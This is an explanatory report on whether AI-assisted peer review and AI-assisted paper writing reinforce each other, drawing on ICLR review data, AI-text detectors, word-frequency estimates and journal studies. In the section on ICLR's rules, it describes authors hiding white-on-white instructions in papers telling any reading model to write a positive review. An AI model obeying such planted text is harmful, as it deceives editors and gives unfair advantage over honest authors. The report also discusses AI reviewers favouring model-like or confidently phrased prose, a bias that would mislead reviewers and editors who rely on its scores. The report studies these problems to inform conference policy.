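# Feedback loops between AI-assisted peer review and AI-assisted scientific writing

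## How peer review works and where AI on both sides could form a loop

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. Authors submit a manuscript, a few specialists read it and write reports, and an editor or committee uses those reports to decide whether to accept it. The chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, gave four reasons for peer review when they explained ICLR's submission rules for 2027: it identifies findings that deserve wide attention, pushes authors to improve their work, signals credibility to outsiders, and helps institutions decide who gets jobs and grants.

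Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, authors have used large language models (LLMs) to draft or reword papers, and reviewers have used them to draft or reword reviews. LLMs are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to write and judge text. A paper or review counts as AI-assisted when a person is responsible for it but an LLM wrote or reworded a noticeable part. LLMs may rate prose that resembles their own higher than other prose. If so, authors would gain by writing that way, more such papers would be accepted, and style could come to count for more than merit. Whether this feedback loop exists depends on who produces the review scores and who reacts to them.

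### One paper's way through a conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where all papers are due by the same deadline. A doctoral student with a new method for finding wrong labels in image collections might submit a paper on it to ICLR 2027, whose call for papers set a deadline of September 25, 2026. The paper carries no names because reviewing is double-blind, which means that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. If the main text exceeds nine pages or reveals who wrote it, ICLR's guidelines for authors prescribe desk rejection, which means that the organizers reject the paper for breaking a rule.

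A paper that passes this check usually gets three or four reviews from people whose expertise and stated preferences fit the topic (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*). Under ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide, reviewers should summarize the claimed contribution, list strong and weak points, make a recommendation with one or two main reasons, and write questions for the authors. They also score the paper. From 2022 to 2025 the overall rating could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and in 2024 and 2025 reviewers also gave separate marks for soundness, contribution and presentation. So writing officially counts, and the guide lists clarity first among possible strengths.

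The reviews for ICLR 2027 were due on November 5. In the next stage, called the rebuttal, the student had about two weeks to reply and could also revise the paper. Reviewers read the reply and each other's reviews, and may change their scores. The authors take no part after that. The area chair, a senior reviewer, weighs the reviews and writes a metareview, a summary that recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare standards across area chairs and help decide borderline papers. Final decisions are due on December 16. In the previous round, ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of valid submissions.

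An area chair can overrule reviewers' scores, but the scores largely determine the decision. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a simple statistical model to 28,476 ICLR papers, using only the mean score, the spread of the scores and the year. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model ranks the accepted one higher about 93% of the time. Anything that affects reviewers' scores, including the paper's prose, can therefore change the decision on a borderline paper.

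Journals, by contrast, receive papers all year round. An editor decides whether to send each manuscript to reviewers and, if so, picks them, often two or three. Reviewers tend to recommend acceptance, revision or rejection without giving a numerical score. A promising manuscript typically goes through one or more rounds of revision, which gives its authors more chances to improve the prose. Most journals keep the reports confidential, so outsiders have little to study.

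### Why so much evidence comes from ICLR

ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a public website, and keeps every paper's page open afterwards, even if the paper is rejected or withdrawn. The two other big machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), also use OpenReview, but few authors there choose to make a rejected paper public. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that NeurIPS 2021 kept reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors opted in.

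A sample of accepted papers cannot show whether AI-assisted papers are rejected more often. It is also biased, because a weak paper that was accepted probably had unusually lenient reviewers. ICLR's records avoid this because they include rejected papers, and anyone can download them. Huang, who calls himself an independent researcher, worked with 134,912 reviews. When complaints about AI-written papers and reviews mounted in November 2025, ICLR (2025) credited its open records with letting the community see the problems.

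However, OpenReview overwrites a reviewer's first score when the reviewer changes it, so the public scores reflect reviewers' judgments after they have read the rebuttal and each other's reviews. Many people at ICLR also study language models, so they probably adopted AI tools earlier than researchers in fields such as ecology, and findings from ICLR may not apply elsewhere.

### The loop, link by link

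The suspected cycle breaks down into five claims:

1. Authors write with language models.
2. Reviewers use language models in ways that affect their scores.
3. The models score model-like prose higher than other prose of equal scientific worth.
4. Authors notice and adapt.
5. Accepted papers become examples for later authors and training text for later models.

Each of these empirical claims could be false independently of the others, and the loop needs the first four to be true. If models did not rate model-like prose more highly, authors might still use them to save time, but reviewing would not push them to do so. If authors never noticed this bias, it would still be unfair, but it would not reinforce itself. The loop does not need the claim about examples and training text, but if that claim is true, the loop would be harder to stop because the judges would change along with the authors.

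Researchers use AI both to write papers and to review them. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lets authors use LLMs and requires a disclosure section, but it only recommends disclosing edits for readability, which is the use that matters most for style. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help, and reviewers who take it must also submit their own unaided assessment. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI while reviewing. But "used" covers many kinds of help, and if a reviewer reaches a verdict alone and then has a model smooth the English, any bias in the model doesn't affect the score.

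The argument depends mainly on the claim about which text models prefer. Sharma and colleagues point to earlier experiments, outside peer review, in which language models rated their own text above other text, an effect called self-preference. But papers are much longer than the answers in those experiments, and reviewers have to assess soundness and significance, so the effect might be weaker or absent in peer review.

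Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. "Delve", a word ChatGPT often uses, became rarer soon after people pointed it out in early 2024 as a sign of ChatGPT's writing. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which is far less conspicuous, kept spreading. So authors do adapt, and within months, but they were reacting to the embarrassment of sounding like ChatGPT rather than the hope of a better review score. Learning what reviewers reward is also harder, because an author sees three or four scores per paper, and the next paper has different content and different reviewers. An author could get feedback faster by asking a model to review the draft and then rewriting it until the model's score goes up.

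The training claim is about accepted papers, but the best test of it used reviews. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained successors on different mixtures of official and generated reviews and tested them on 2,000 held-out papers. As the generated share rose from 0% to 100%, the successors' ratings became less spread out. The rating 3 fell from 20.1% to 11.2% of all ratings, and separate reviews of the same paper became about 11% more similar. Judgments did narrow, but the training data was far more concentrated than a commercial model's is likely to be. The result also leaves open whether training on AI-assisted *papers* would strengthen a model's preference for their style.

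### Preference, leniency and clarity

If AI-assisted reviews give AI-assisted papers high scores, at least three explanations fit equally well. The models may favour AI-assisted writing. The reviews may be lenient, scoring every paper higher than other reviewers would. Or AI assistance may have made the papers clearer, so the high scores reflect a real improvement.

Take the student's paper on wrong labels again. It now exists in two versions with the same method and results, one in the student's own English and one that a language model has reworded. An unaided reviewer and an AI-assisted reviewer score both. These invented scores show what each explanation would produce if it alone were at work:

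| Explanation | Unaided reviewer, student's wording | Unaided reviewer, model's wording | AI-assisted reviewer, student's wording | AI-assisted reviewer, model's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for AI prose | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Leniency towards all papers | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward for clarity | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The outer columns are identical in every row, so anyone who compares only "no AI anywhere" with "AI on both sides" finds one extra point and cannot tell where it came from. The middle columns differ between rows, which makes it possible to identify the source. The relevant quantity is the rewording's gain with the AI-assisted reviewer minus its gain with the unaided one. This is (6 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 1 under preference, (6 − 6) − (5 − 5) = 0 under leniency, and (6 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 0 under clarity. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction effect, and Sharma and colleagues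 set out to estimate it from real reviews.

The explanations also have different consequences. If AI-assisted reviewers are more lenient, the student has no reason to use a model, because such a reviewer gives the paper a 6 either way. The score then depends on which reviewer the paper is assigned. If the model makes the paper clearer, the student has a reason to use it, but readers benefit too. The troubling case is that AI-assisted reviewers prefer model-written text, because the student can then gain a point without any benefit to readers.

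Real data are harder to interpret than the cases in the table, because hardly anyone submits the same science twice in different words. AI-assisted papers may therefore differ from the rest in quality as well as style. The clarity row is also hard to interpret, because people reward good prose too. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross had 30 economists judge papers by doctoral students, some in the original and some after language editing. The economists rated the edited versions higher and were more likely to accept them for a conference, perhaps because they understood those papers better or because they took good English for a sign of good economics.

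That sign is becoming unreliable. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared preprints with and without statistical traces of AI writing. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for preprints without the traces, but a worse chance for those with them. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) suggests that polishing by a model also makes papers denser and harder for outsiders to follow. An interaction effect of zero would therefore not fully rule out a problem with the models, because if people and models both rewarded the same empty polish, authors would still have a reason to supply it. Experiments that change one feature of the wording at a time are more informative here. In one such experiment, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues,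 2026) found that AI reviewers reward confident phrasing, which does not make a text clearer.

### The case for AI help

AI help is not bad in itself, and the old system put researchers who write in a second language at a disadvantage. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among those with a single English-language paper, between 36% and 38% of non-native speakers said that a journal had rejected their work because of its English, compared with 14.4% of native speakers. Non-native speakers also reported being asked to improve their English during revision 12.5 times as often as native speakers. These figures are self-reported, and rejected authors may blame the language too readily, but that would not easily explain gaps this large. A lack of output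 doesn't explain them either, since *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* found that non-native speakers in the early and middle stages of their careers publish more than native speakers when papers in all languages are counted.

Language models reduce that burden, and the people who bear it have adopted them. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) bases the finding in its title on more than two million biomedical papers. Kusumegi and colleagues linked the adoption of AI writing help to a rise in output of 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on field and background. The top figure is for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions who post on the biology preprint server bioRxiv. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that the tools caused the whole rise, since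 people who are about to write more may also be more likely to start using a tool. Still, a rule that punished AI prose as such would fall hardest on researchers who already had to work harder to be heard.

Reviewers also need relief from their workload. The work is almost always unpaid, and Verma notes that much of it falls on graduate students, postdocs and junior professors, while submissions keep growing. The ICLR chairs see a shortage of experts as the root cause. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, so they increased the workload without adding reviewers.

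Human review is also inconsistent, which makes it a modest standard for AI review to beat. At NeurIPS 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues had two independent committees review each of 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23.0% of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Huang estimates a similar disagreement rate of 20–25% for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend.

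A language model that applied one standard to every paper could make peer review depend less on luck, but its scores could also be consistently wrong. When three reviewers err in different directions, averaging their scores partly cancels the errors. If all three rely on the same model and it favours a certain style, their scores share that bias and averaging does not remove it. Authors can also learn which style the model favours.

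## ICLR 2026: counting AI text in papers and reviews

When ICLR published its reviews in November 2025, some authors, including Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a language model had written them. Nature's news story *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reports that the reviews that bothered Neubig were wordy, full of bullet points, and asked for statistical analyses that reviewers in his field don't usually request. These signs weren't proof, so he offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan all the submissions and reviews for AI text. Max Spero responded the next day. He is chief executive of Pangram Labs, a New York company that makes detectors, software that classifies a text as human-written, AI-edited or AI-written.

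Other authors found evidence of AI use in the reviews they received without using a detector. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several of their cases. One reviewer pasted in a model's answer without removing its chatty opening line. Another complained that a paper had too much empty space, probably because the model could not read the figures and treated them as blanks. These cases show that some reviewers were delegating the work to models, but they are too few to estimate a rate across the conference's more than 75,000 reviews.

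### Pangram's scan

Pangram scanned 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews, nearly all of them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), the company's own account, describes the method. Pangram extracted each paper's main text from its PDF and removed the formatting, because language models often produce a particular style of headings and lists, and the detector might have classified text by that style instead of by its words. The detector then classified each paper segment by segment, and the paper's result is the percentage of segments flagged as AI text. For the reviews, Pangram used a newer program, EditLens, which sorts texts into five classes: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, moderately AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, and fully AI-generated.

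EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram classed 61% of papers as mostly human-written, meaning that it labelled at most 10% of each paper's text as AI-generated. It classed 9% as more than half AI text, and about 30% fell in between. It labelled several hundred papers as fully AI-generated. The true number was somewhat higher, since ICLR had already desk-rejected and removed some such papers before Pangram downloaded the rest.

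ICLR papers received about four reviews each. If the fully AI-generated reviews had been spread randomly across papers, a paper with four reviews would have had a 0.79⁴ (about 39%) chance of getting none. So roughly three papers in five would have received at least one.

Mistaking human reviews for AI text can't explain the 21% figure, unless human reviewers' prose has changed a great deal since 2022. Pangram ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews, nearly all of which were written before ChatGPT existed. EditLens labelled none of them as fully AI-generated, but wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only about eight false positives among 75,800 reviews, compared with the count of 15,899.

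The check cannot show how well the detector separates "heavily edited" from "fully generated" reviews, because the 2022 reviews contained neither. Suppose a reviewer reads a paper, decides that it deserves a 3, writes six points in Chinese and asks a model to turn them into an English review. The text is fairly labeled "fully AI-generated" because a model wrote every sentence, but the reviewer judged the paper. Emi took the higher average scores of AI-generated reviews as a sign that reviewers had let AI judge the papers too. That inference is weak, since generous reviewers might also be the ones who use AI most.

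Pangram also sells the detector, so a high count is good advertising. EditLens was in a private test for customers at the time, and Emi's post ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. However, Pangram put its results for individual papers and reviews on a public website, where authors could check the results for their own papers against how they had written them.

The percentages for papers also need care. NeurIPS (2026) explained Pangram scores when it scanned its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. A score of 100% means that every word lies in a stretch of text where the detector found AI-generated material, not that a model wrote every word. A paper could get a very high score if its authors let a model reword two sentences in each paragraph.

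### Estimating the AI share from word frequencies

AI text can also be counted without classifying individual reviews. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used only the frequencies of certain words to estimate what fraction of a large body of text came from a language model. They call this fraction α, the AI share.

One word is enough to see the idea. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of reviews that people wrote and in 1.1% of reviews that a model wrote. In this year's reviews, whose origin nobody knows, it appears in 0.3%. If a fraction α of this year's reviews came from the model, the observed rate must be a mixture of the two known rates:

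0.3% = (1 − α) × 0.1% + α × 1.1%

Solving for α gives (0.3 − 0.1) / (1.1 − 0.1) = 0.2, so the AI share is 20%. The calculation doesn't identify which reviews the model wrote, because most AI-written reviews don't contain "meticulous" and some human-written ones do.

A single word is too unreliable, so Liang and colleagues used all adjectives except the technical terms that authors had listed as keywords for their papers. They took reviews that people had certainly written, then had a language model review the same papers with the same instructions. For each adjective t, they calculated the fraction of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the fraction of AI sentences that contain it, q(t).

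Next they calculated how probable each sentence x in the target reviews would be if a person had written it. This is P(x), which they got by multiplying p(t) for every adjective in the sentence and 1 − p(t) for every adjective on the list that the sentence lacks. The same calculation with q(t) gives Q(x), the probability under the model. The estimate of α is the value that makes the whole collection most probable, that is, the value that maximizes

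L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all sentences. This reduces to the simple calculation above if there is only one word. Write r for the mixed rate (1 − α)p + αq, and suppose that k of n texts contain the word. Then L = k log r + (n − k) log(1 − r), which is largest when r = k/n. In other words, the best α is the one at which the predicted rate equals the observed rate.

To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions and checked whether it recovered those proportions. Its errors were less than a third as large as those of the best detectors they compared it with. The method relied on large shifts in word frequency. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

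They estimated that models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text, depending on the conference, at ICLR 2024 and the 2023 editions of NeurIPS, EMNLP (language processing) and CoRL (robot learning). The estimate was 10.6% for ICLR and 16.9% for EMNLP.

The estimated share of AI text was higher in reviews that were submitted within three days of the deadline, cited no scholarly work, or came with low self-rated confidence. It was also higher among reviewers who never replied to authors' rebuttals. This pattern fits reviewers who were short of time or unsure of the material better than those who only wanted help with English. But these are correlations across thousands of reviews, and many reviewers who used a model may have done so carefully.

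The method becomes less reliable over time because it assumes that p and q stay the same. In the invented example, suppose reviewers switch to a newer model that uses "meticulous" in only 0.6% of its reviews. If the true AI share is still 20%, the observed rate falls to 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 0.2%. Assuming the old rate of 1.1% for AI reviews then gives an α of 10%, half the true value. The error can also go the other way. If people pick up the word from reading AI text and start using it in 0.2% of their own reviews, a year without any AI reviews will also produce an estimate of 10%. The case of "delve" showed that such shifts can happen within months, so the reference texts need to be updated regularly, and purely human ones are getting harder to find.

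### Why the yearly figures do not line up

Later researchers counted in other ways. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on the ICLR 2024 reviews and concluded that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of them with AI assistance. Sharma and colleagues applied the word-frequency method to one document at a time and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if its α was above 15%.

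| Conference | Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, EMNLP and CoRL 2023, ICLR 2024 | Liang and colleagues | AI share of all review text | 6.5–16.9% (ICLR: 10.6%) |
| ICLR 2024 | Russo and colleagues | AI-assisted reviews, as a lower bound | at least 15.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Reviews with α above 15% | 26.65% |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Papers with α above 15% | 3.31% |
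| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Metareviews with α above 15% | about 49% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Reviews with any AI involvement | over 50% |
| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Papers with more than half AI text | 9% |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | NeurIPS | Papers with AI text found throughout | 28.2% |

ICLR reviewers write in the autumn before the conference, so the ICLR 2024 figures cover late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. The figures in the right-hand column do not form a time series.

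The two figures for ICLR 2024 describe the same reviews, but one is a share of text and the other a share of documents, so they can differ without contradicting each other. If 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted and a model had written two-thirds of the text in each, about 10.5% of all review text would be AI-written, almost exactly the share Liang and colleagues found. The close match shouldn't carry much weight, because 15.8% is a minimum and the two groups used different tools.

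The ICLR 2025 figure of 26.65% is closer in definition to Pangram's "over half" for ICLR 2026 than to its 21%. The 2025 figure includes every review with more than a modest amount of AI text, whereas the 21% includes only the most extreme class. On the closer comparison, AI use about doubled, even though the fall from 26.65% to 21% looks like a decline. The closer comparison is still loose, because Pangram's broader category includes light edits that would not reach an α of 15%.

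Estimates made with one method are better evidence of growth than figures from different teams. Sharma and colleagues applied the same procedure to several years of ICLR reviews and found that the AI-assisted share had almost doubled in the latest year.

The figures for papers are the hardest to reconcile. Sharma and colleagues found that 3.31% of ICLR 2025 papers had an AI share above 15%, while Pangram found that 39% of ICLR 2026 papers had an AI share above 10%. Researchers took up better tools in between, but that is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise. Some of the gap must come from measurement. Sharma and colleagues based their AI vocabulary on texts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and acknowledged that they might miss text from Claude or Gemini. Pangram's method can overcount, because it can classify a whole segment as AI text when a model wrote only part of it. The true figure for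 ICLR 2025 was probably well above 3.31%, but no one has measured it with a method that would settle the question.

In the NeurIPS scan, 273 of 969 position papers got a score of 100%. NeurIPS found this surprisingly high because the same detector had classed only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. But the difference can't show how much AI writing grew in half a year. Position papers consist mostly of argument, which is easier to hand to a model than experiments are, and they had not passed peer review, as the ICLR papers had.

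Across all the methods, reviews contain more AI text than papers do, and nearly half of the ICLR 2025 metareviews were over the threshold. Language models are good at summarizing other reviews, so area chairs may have used them to write metareviews without letting them decide. For the feedback loop, the counts support the claim that authors write with language models. They support only part of the claim about reviewers, because they establish that models wrote much of the text but can't show whether models also influenced the scores.

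### What ICLR prohibited and what it punished

ICLR had anticipated the problem and published two rules for the 2026 conference. Authors, reviewers and area chairs had to disclose any use of a language model, and they remained responsible for what they submitted, even if a model had written it. Authors could use a model for anything from correcting grammar to drafting whole sections, or as a research assistant. Reviewers could use one to improve the grammar and clarity of a review.

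ICLR did not ban AI-generated reviews outright, but it said that a reviewer who had a model write a review from scratch risked breaking the conference's Code of Ethics, either by passing on the model's false statements or by giving a confidential manuscript to an outside service. The penalty could be desk rejection of all the reviewer's own papers. Some authors had hidden instructions in their papers, for example in white text on a white background, for any model that read the file to write a positive review. ICLR treated this as attempted collusion, and if the instructions worked, it held the reviewer responsible too.

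In response to the complaints of November 2025, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected. ICLR would use AI detectors only to decide which papers and reviews area chairs should look at first. Because detectors make mistakes, it said it would act against a paper only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a reference to a nonexistent paper.

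ICLR's next steps were milder, at least for reviewers. In a March 2026 retrospective, it said it had run two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one sign of low quality among others, such as a review being only two sentences long. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model for the wording if their judgments were reasonable. Reviewers with repeated low-quality flags would be removed from the reviewer pool, as in earlier years. ICLR did not say how many reviews it flagged or how many reviewers it penalized.

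ICLR was stricter with papers than with reviews because it could prove that a paper contained fake references, which language models sometimes invent. It used software that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked them again by hand, so at least three people looked at each suspicious paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with confirmed fake references but let authors appeal. It desk-rejected a total of 779 submissions for this and other violations, and said that fake references partly explained the unusually high number.

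This was a sensible way to enforce the rules without accusing innocent people, but it does little about the feedback loop. A plausible review with no invented references can sustain the loop if a model's bias toward the prose makes the score a point too high, and the procedure would not detect that.

A security breach made matters worse midway through the discussion period, when someone used a flaw in OpenReview to collect and publish the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, reset all scores to their values before the rebuttal and assigned new area chairs to every submission. As a result, the people responsible for judging the suspicious reviews changed partway through, and the new ones had extra work. One advantage of the reset for researchers is that the scores, unlike those from other years, date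 from before reviewers had read the authors' replies.

### From 19,525 submissions to perhaps 56,000

The workload was rising quickly even without the breach. ICLR's fact sheet lists 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, an increase of 68%. The number of area chairs nearly doubled, from 823 to 1,634, but the number of reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), a summary of the Nature story, reports that reviewers had an average of five papers to review in two weeks. Bharath Hariharan, the senior program chair, called that load much higher than in the past. Liang and colleagues had found the most AI text under this kind of pressure.

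The available submission figures for ICLR 2027 are unofficial. In a post on October 8, Hiemstra (2026) mentions 60,000 submissions, but the attached screenshot of a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou shows 55,972, more than in all earlier years of the conference combined. It isn't clear whether the table leaves out incomplete or invalid submissions, as ICLR's figure for 2026 does. If 55,972 is about right, submissions almost tripled in a year, and the conference would need about 218,000 reviews to match the number per paper in 2026.

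The program chairs had expected growth and tried to limit it. Under the rules for 2027, nobody may be an author of more than 20 papers. Each author may also appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, meaning someone who has already published at a major conference or journal in the field. ICLR explained the second limit with data from 2026. It had desk-rejected a quarter of the submissions that had no author on the reviewing committee, and it accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of the others. The chairs wrote that many of these submissions were clearly low-quality or AI-generated, but that many were excellent. The cap of 20 papers has much less effect, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before.

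The ICLR guidelines for authors also require every paper with a qualified author to have one who signs up for at least three reviews, and anyone with three or more papers to do at least six. One person's three reviews can satisfy the requirement for two papers, and papers by newcomers are exempt. If everybody did only the minimum, the conference would get fewer than three reviews per paper, so many people will have to do more. The chairs are trying to protect reviewers' time, but the rule also brings in people who might rather not review and can easily use AI to save effort.

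From September 11 to 18, ICLR itself let authors submit drafts to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses Gemini models to look for technical errors, weak experiments and unclear English. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that only the authors see the feedback and that it plays no part in the review. In earlier trials, 85% of participants at a theory conference said that their paper had become clearer, and 31% of the responding ICML authors with experimental results said that the feedback had led them to run new experiments. These figures come from people who chose to respond, and Google staff co-signed the announcement that reports them. Still, new experiments improve a paper's substance. The advice on clarity is riskier because it invites authors to revise until the tool stops flagging problems,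 and detectors won't find any trace of this if authors type in the changes themselves.

ICLR has changed its disclosure rules too. In 2026 authors had to disclose any use of AI. For 2027 they must report AI help with translation, hypotheses, proofs, experimental design and the interpretation of results, among other things. ICLR treats drafting parts of the paper like editing, and only recommends disclosing it. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the science, but authors can have a model draft a whole paper without having to disclose it, so the disclosures won't be a reliable way to count AI-written papers.

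The rules for reviewers became stricter. Reviewers who use a model must submit their exchanges with it and their unaided first assessment. ICLR does not show these texts to authors, but senior area chairs and program chairs may read them. Using AI to write the first assessment counts as misrepresentation, as does a large mismatch between that assessment and the final review. The penalties again include desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers. If reviewers comply, ICLR will have a record of their judgments before and after they used a model, which no outside scan can provide. However, the reviewers who most want to hide their AI use are the least likely to report it honestly.

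The ICLR 2027 reviews came out in early November 2026, and so far people have published examples from them but no new count of AI text. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gathered posts by annoyed authors. Ravid Shwartz Ziv showed three reviews, two with nearly the same stock sentence and a third that began with a chatbot's cheerful offer of a review. Hanchen Li of Berkeley reported that a reviewer had asked what a standard deviation was, though 机器之心 pointed out that the post lacked the context needed to judge the request. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin complained that a language model can list a hundred limitations of any paper, even a great one, but AI reviewers don't seem able to identify which of them would justify rejection.

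Konstantin Grotov had the opposite experience. He disclosed that he had used AI to help write his paper, as the conference asked, and one of his reviews was mainly about his use of AI. He accepted that a reviewer may raise the matter, but thought the reviewer should show how it had damaged the results or their credibility. If other authors conclude that disclosure lowers their scores, they will still use the tools but not disclose it.

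## Journals: AI text in manuscripts and reports, and what authors disclose

Cancer research is a useful comparison because ICLR may not be typical of other fields. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* covers 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Evanko and Di Natale, both AACR employees, ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer reports that the journals received from 2021 to 2024.

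Before ChatGPT, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from 2021 to the third quarter of 2022, and even fewer methods sections and reports. Detections rose steeply from early 2023. In 2024 the detector flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewer reports.

Manuscripts at these journals contained more AI text than reviews did, whereas at ICLR reviews contained more. Part of the reason may be that the 23% figure comes from abstracts, where Evanko and Di Natale expected authors to use AI most, so it probably overstates the share for whole manuscripts. Journal reviewers can also decline an invitation when they are busy, whereas ICLR's reviewers had a heavy load and a short deadline.

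The journals had also banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. The number of flagged reports fell from 46 to 34 in the fourth quarter of that year. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but their counts give 26%. The rise then resumed, with 348 flagged reports in 2024, an average of 87 per quarter and nearly twice the number before the ban. There might have been more without the ban, but it clearly didn't end reviewers' use of generative AI.

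The detector could not distinguish between text that a model had generated, translated or edited. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, so translation and editing probably account for much of the AI text in manuscripts. Editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI text, wherever its authors worked.

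The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) reports from the AACR study that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI. This presumably refers to authors whose text the detector had flagged, since just under 25% of *all* authors would roughly match the 23% of abstracts flagged and leave no shortfall in disclosure. The early rejections were associated with AI text that the detector found, and most of those authors had apparently disclosed nothing, so the rejections don't support the article's interpretation that they reflect bias against disclosed AI use.

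### Submissions and decisions at a management journal

The AACR figures don't show why editors rejected these manuscripts. In *More Versus Better*, the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) looked into this question at their own journal, using 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored the abstracts and reviews with Pangram's detector, and confirmed in a sample of 230 full manuscripts that those with high-scoring abstracts usually had a lot of AI text in the rest.

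The journal received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the same months two years earlier. The number of submissions with little or no AI text fell, so papers with more of it account for all of the growth. That alone doesn't prove AI led to the extra papers, since authors who would have submitted anyway may have started using it.

Gartenberg and colleagues strengthen the case by comparing business schools. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks schools by their publications in 24 journals, including Organization Science. The study took the 48 schools whose output in those journals had risen most after the ranking began in 2005, and matched them with 48 schools that had started from a similar level but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions grew more at the schools that had responded to the ranking, and the whole difference came from papers with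 AI text. Authors at those schools seem to be reacting to employers who count publications, which would be a reason to write more papers with AI even if no reviewer cared about style.

The papers with the most AI text did badly:

| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
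| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column exaggerates the gap somewhat. Of the 144 papers in the bottom row that went to reviewers, 46 had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, presumably because they were still under review. Among papers with a decision, 15 of 98 (15%) were invited to revise, compared with 329 of 1,453 (23%) in the top row. So most of the gap arises before reviewers see the paper.

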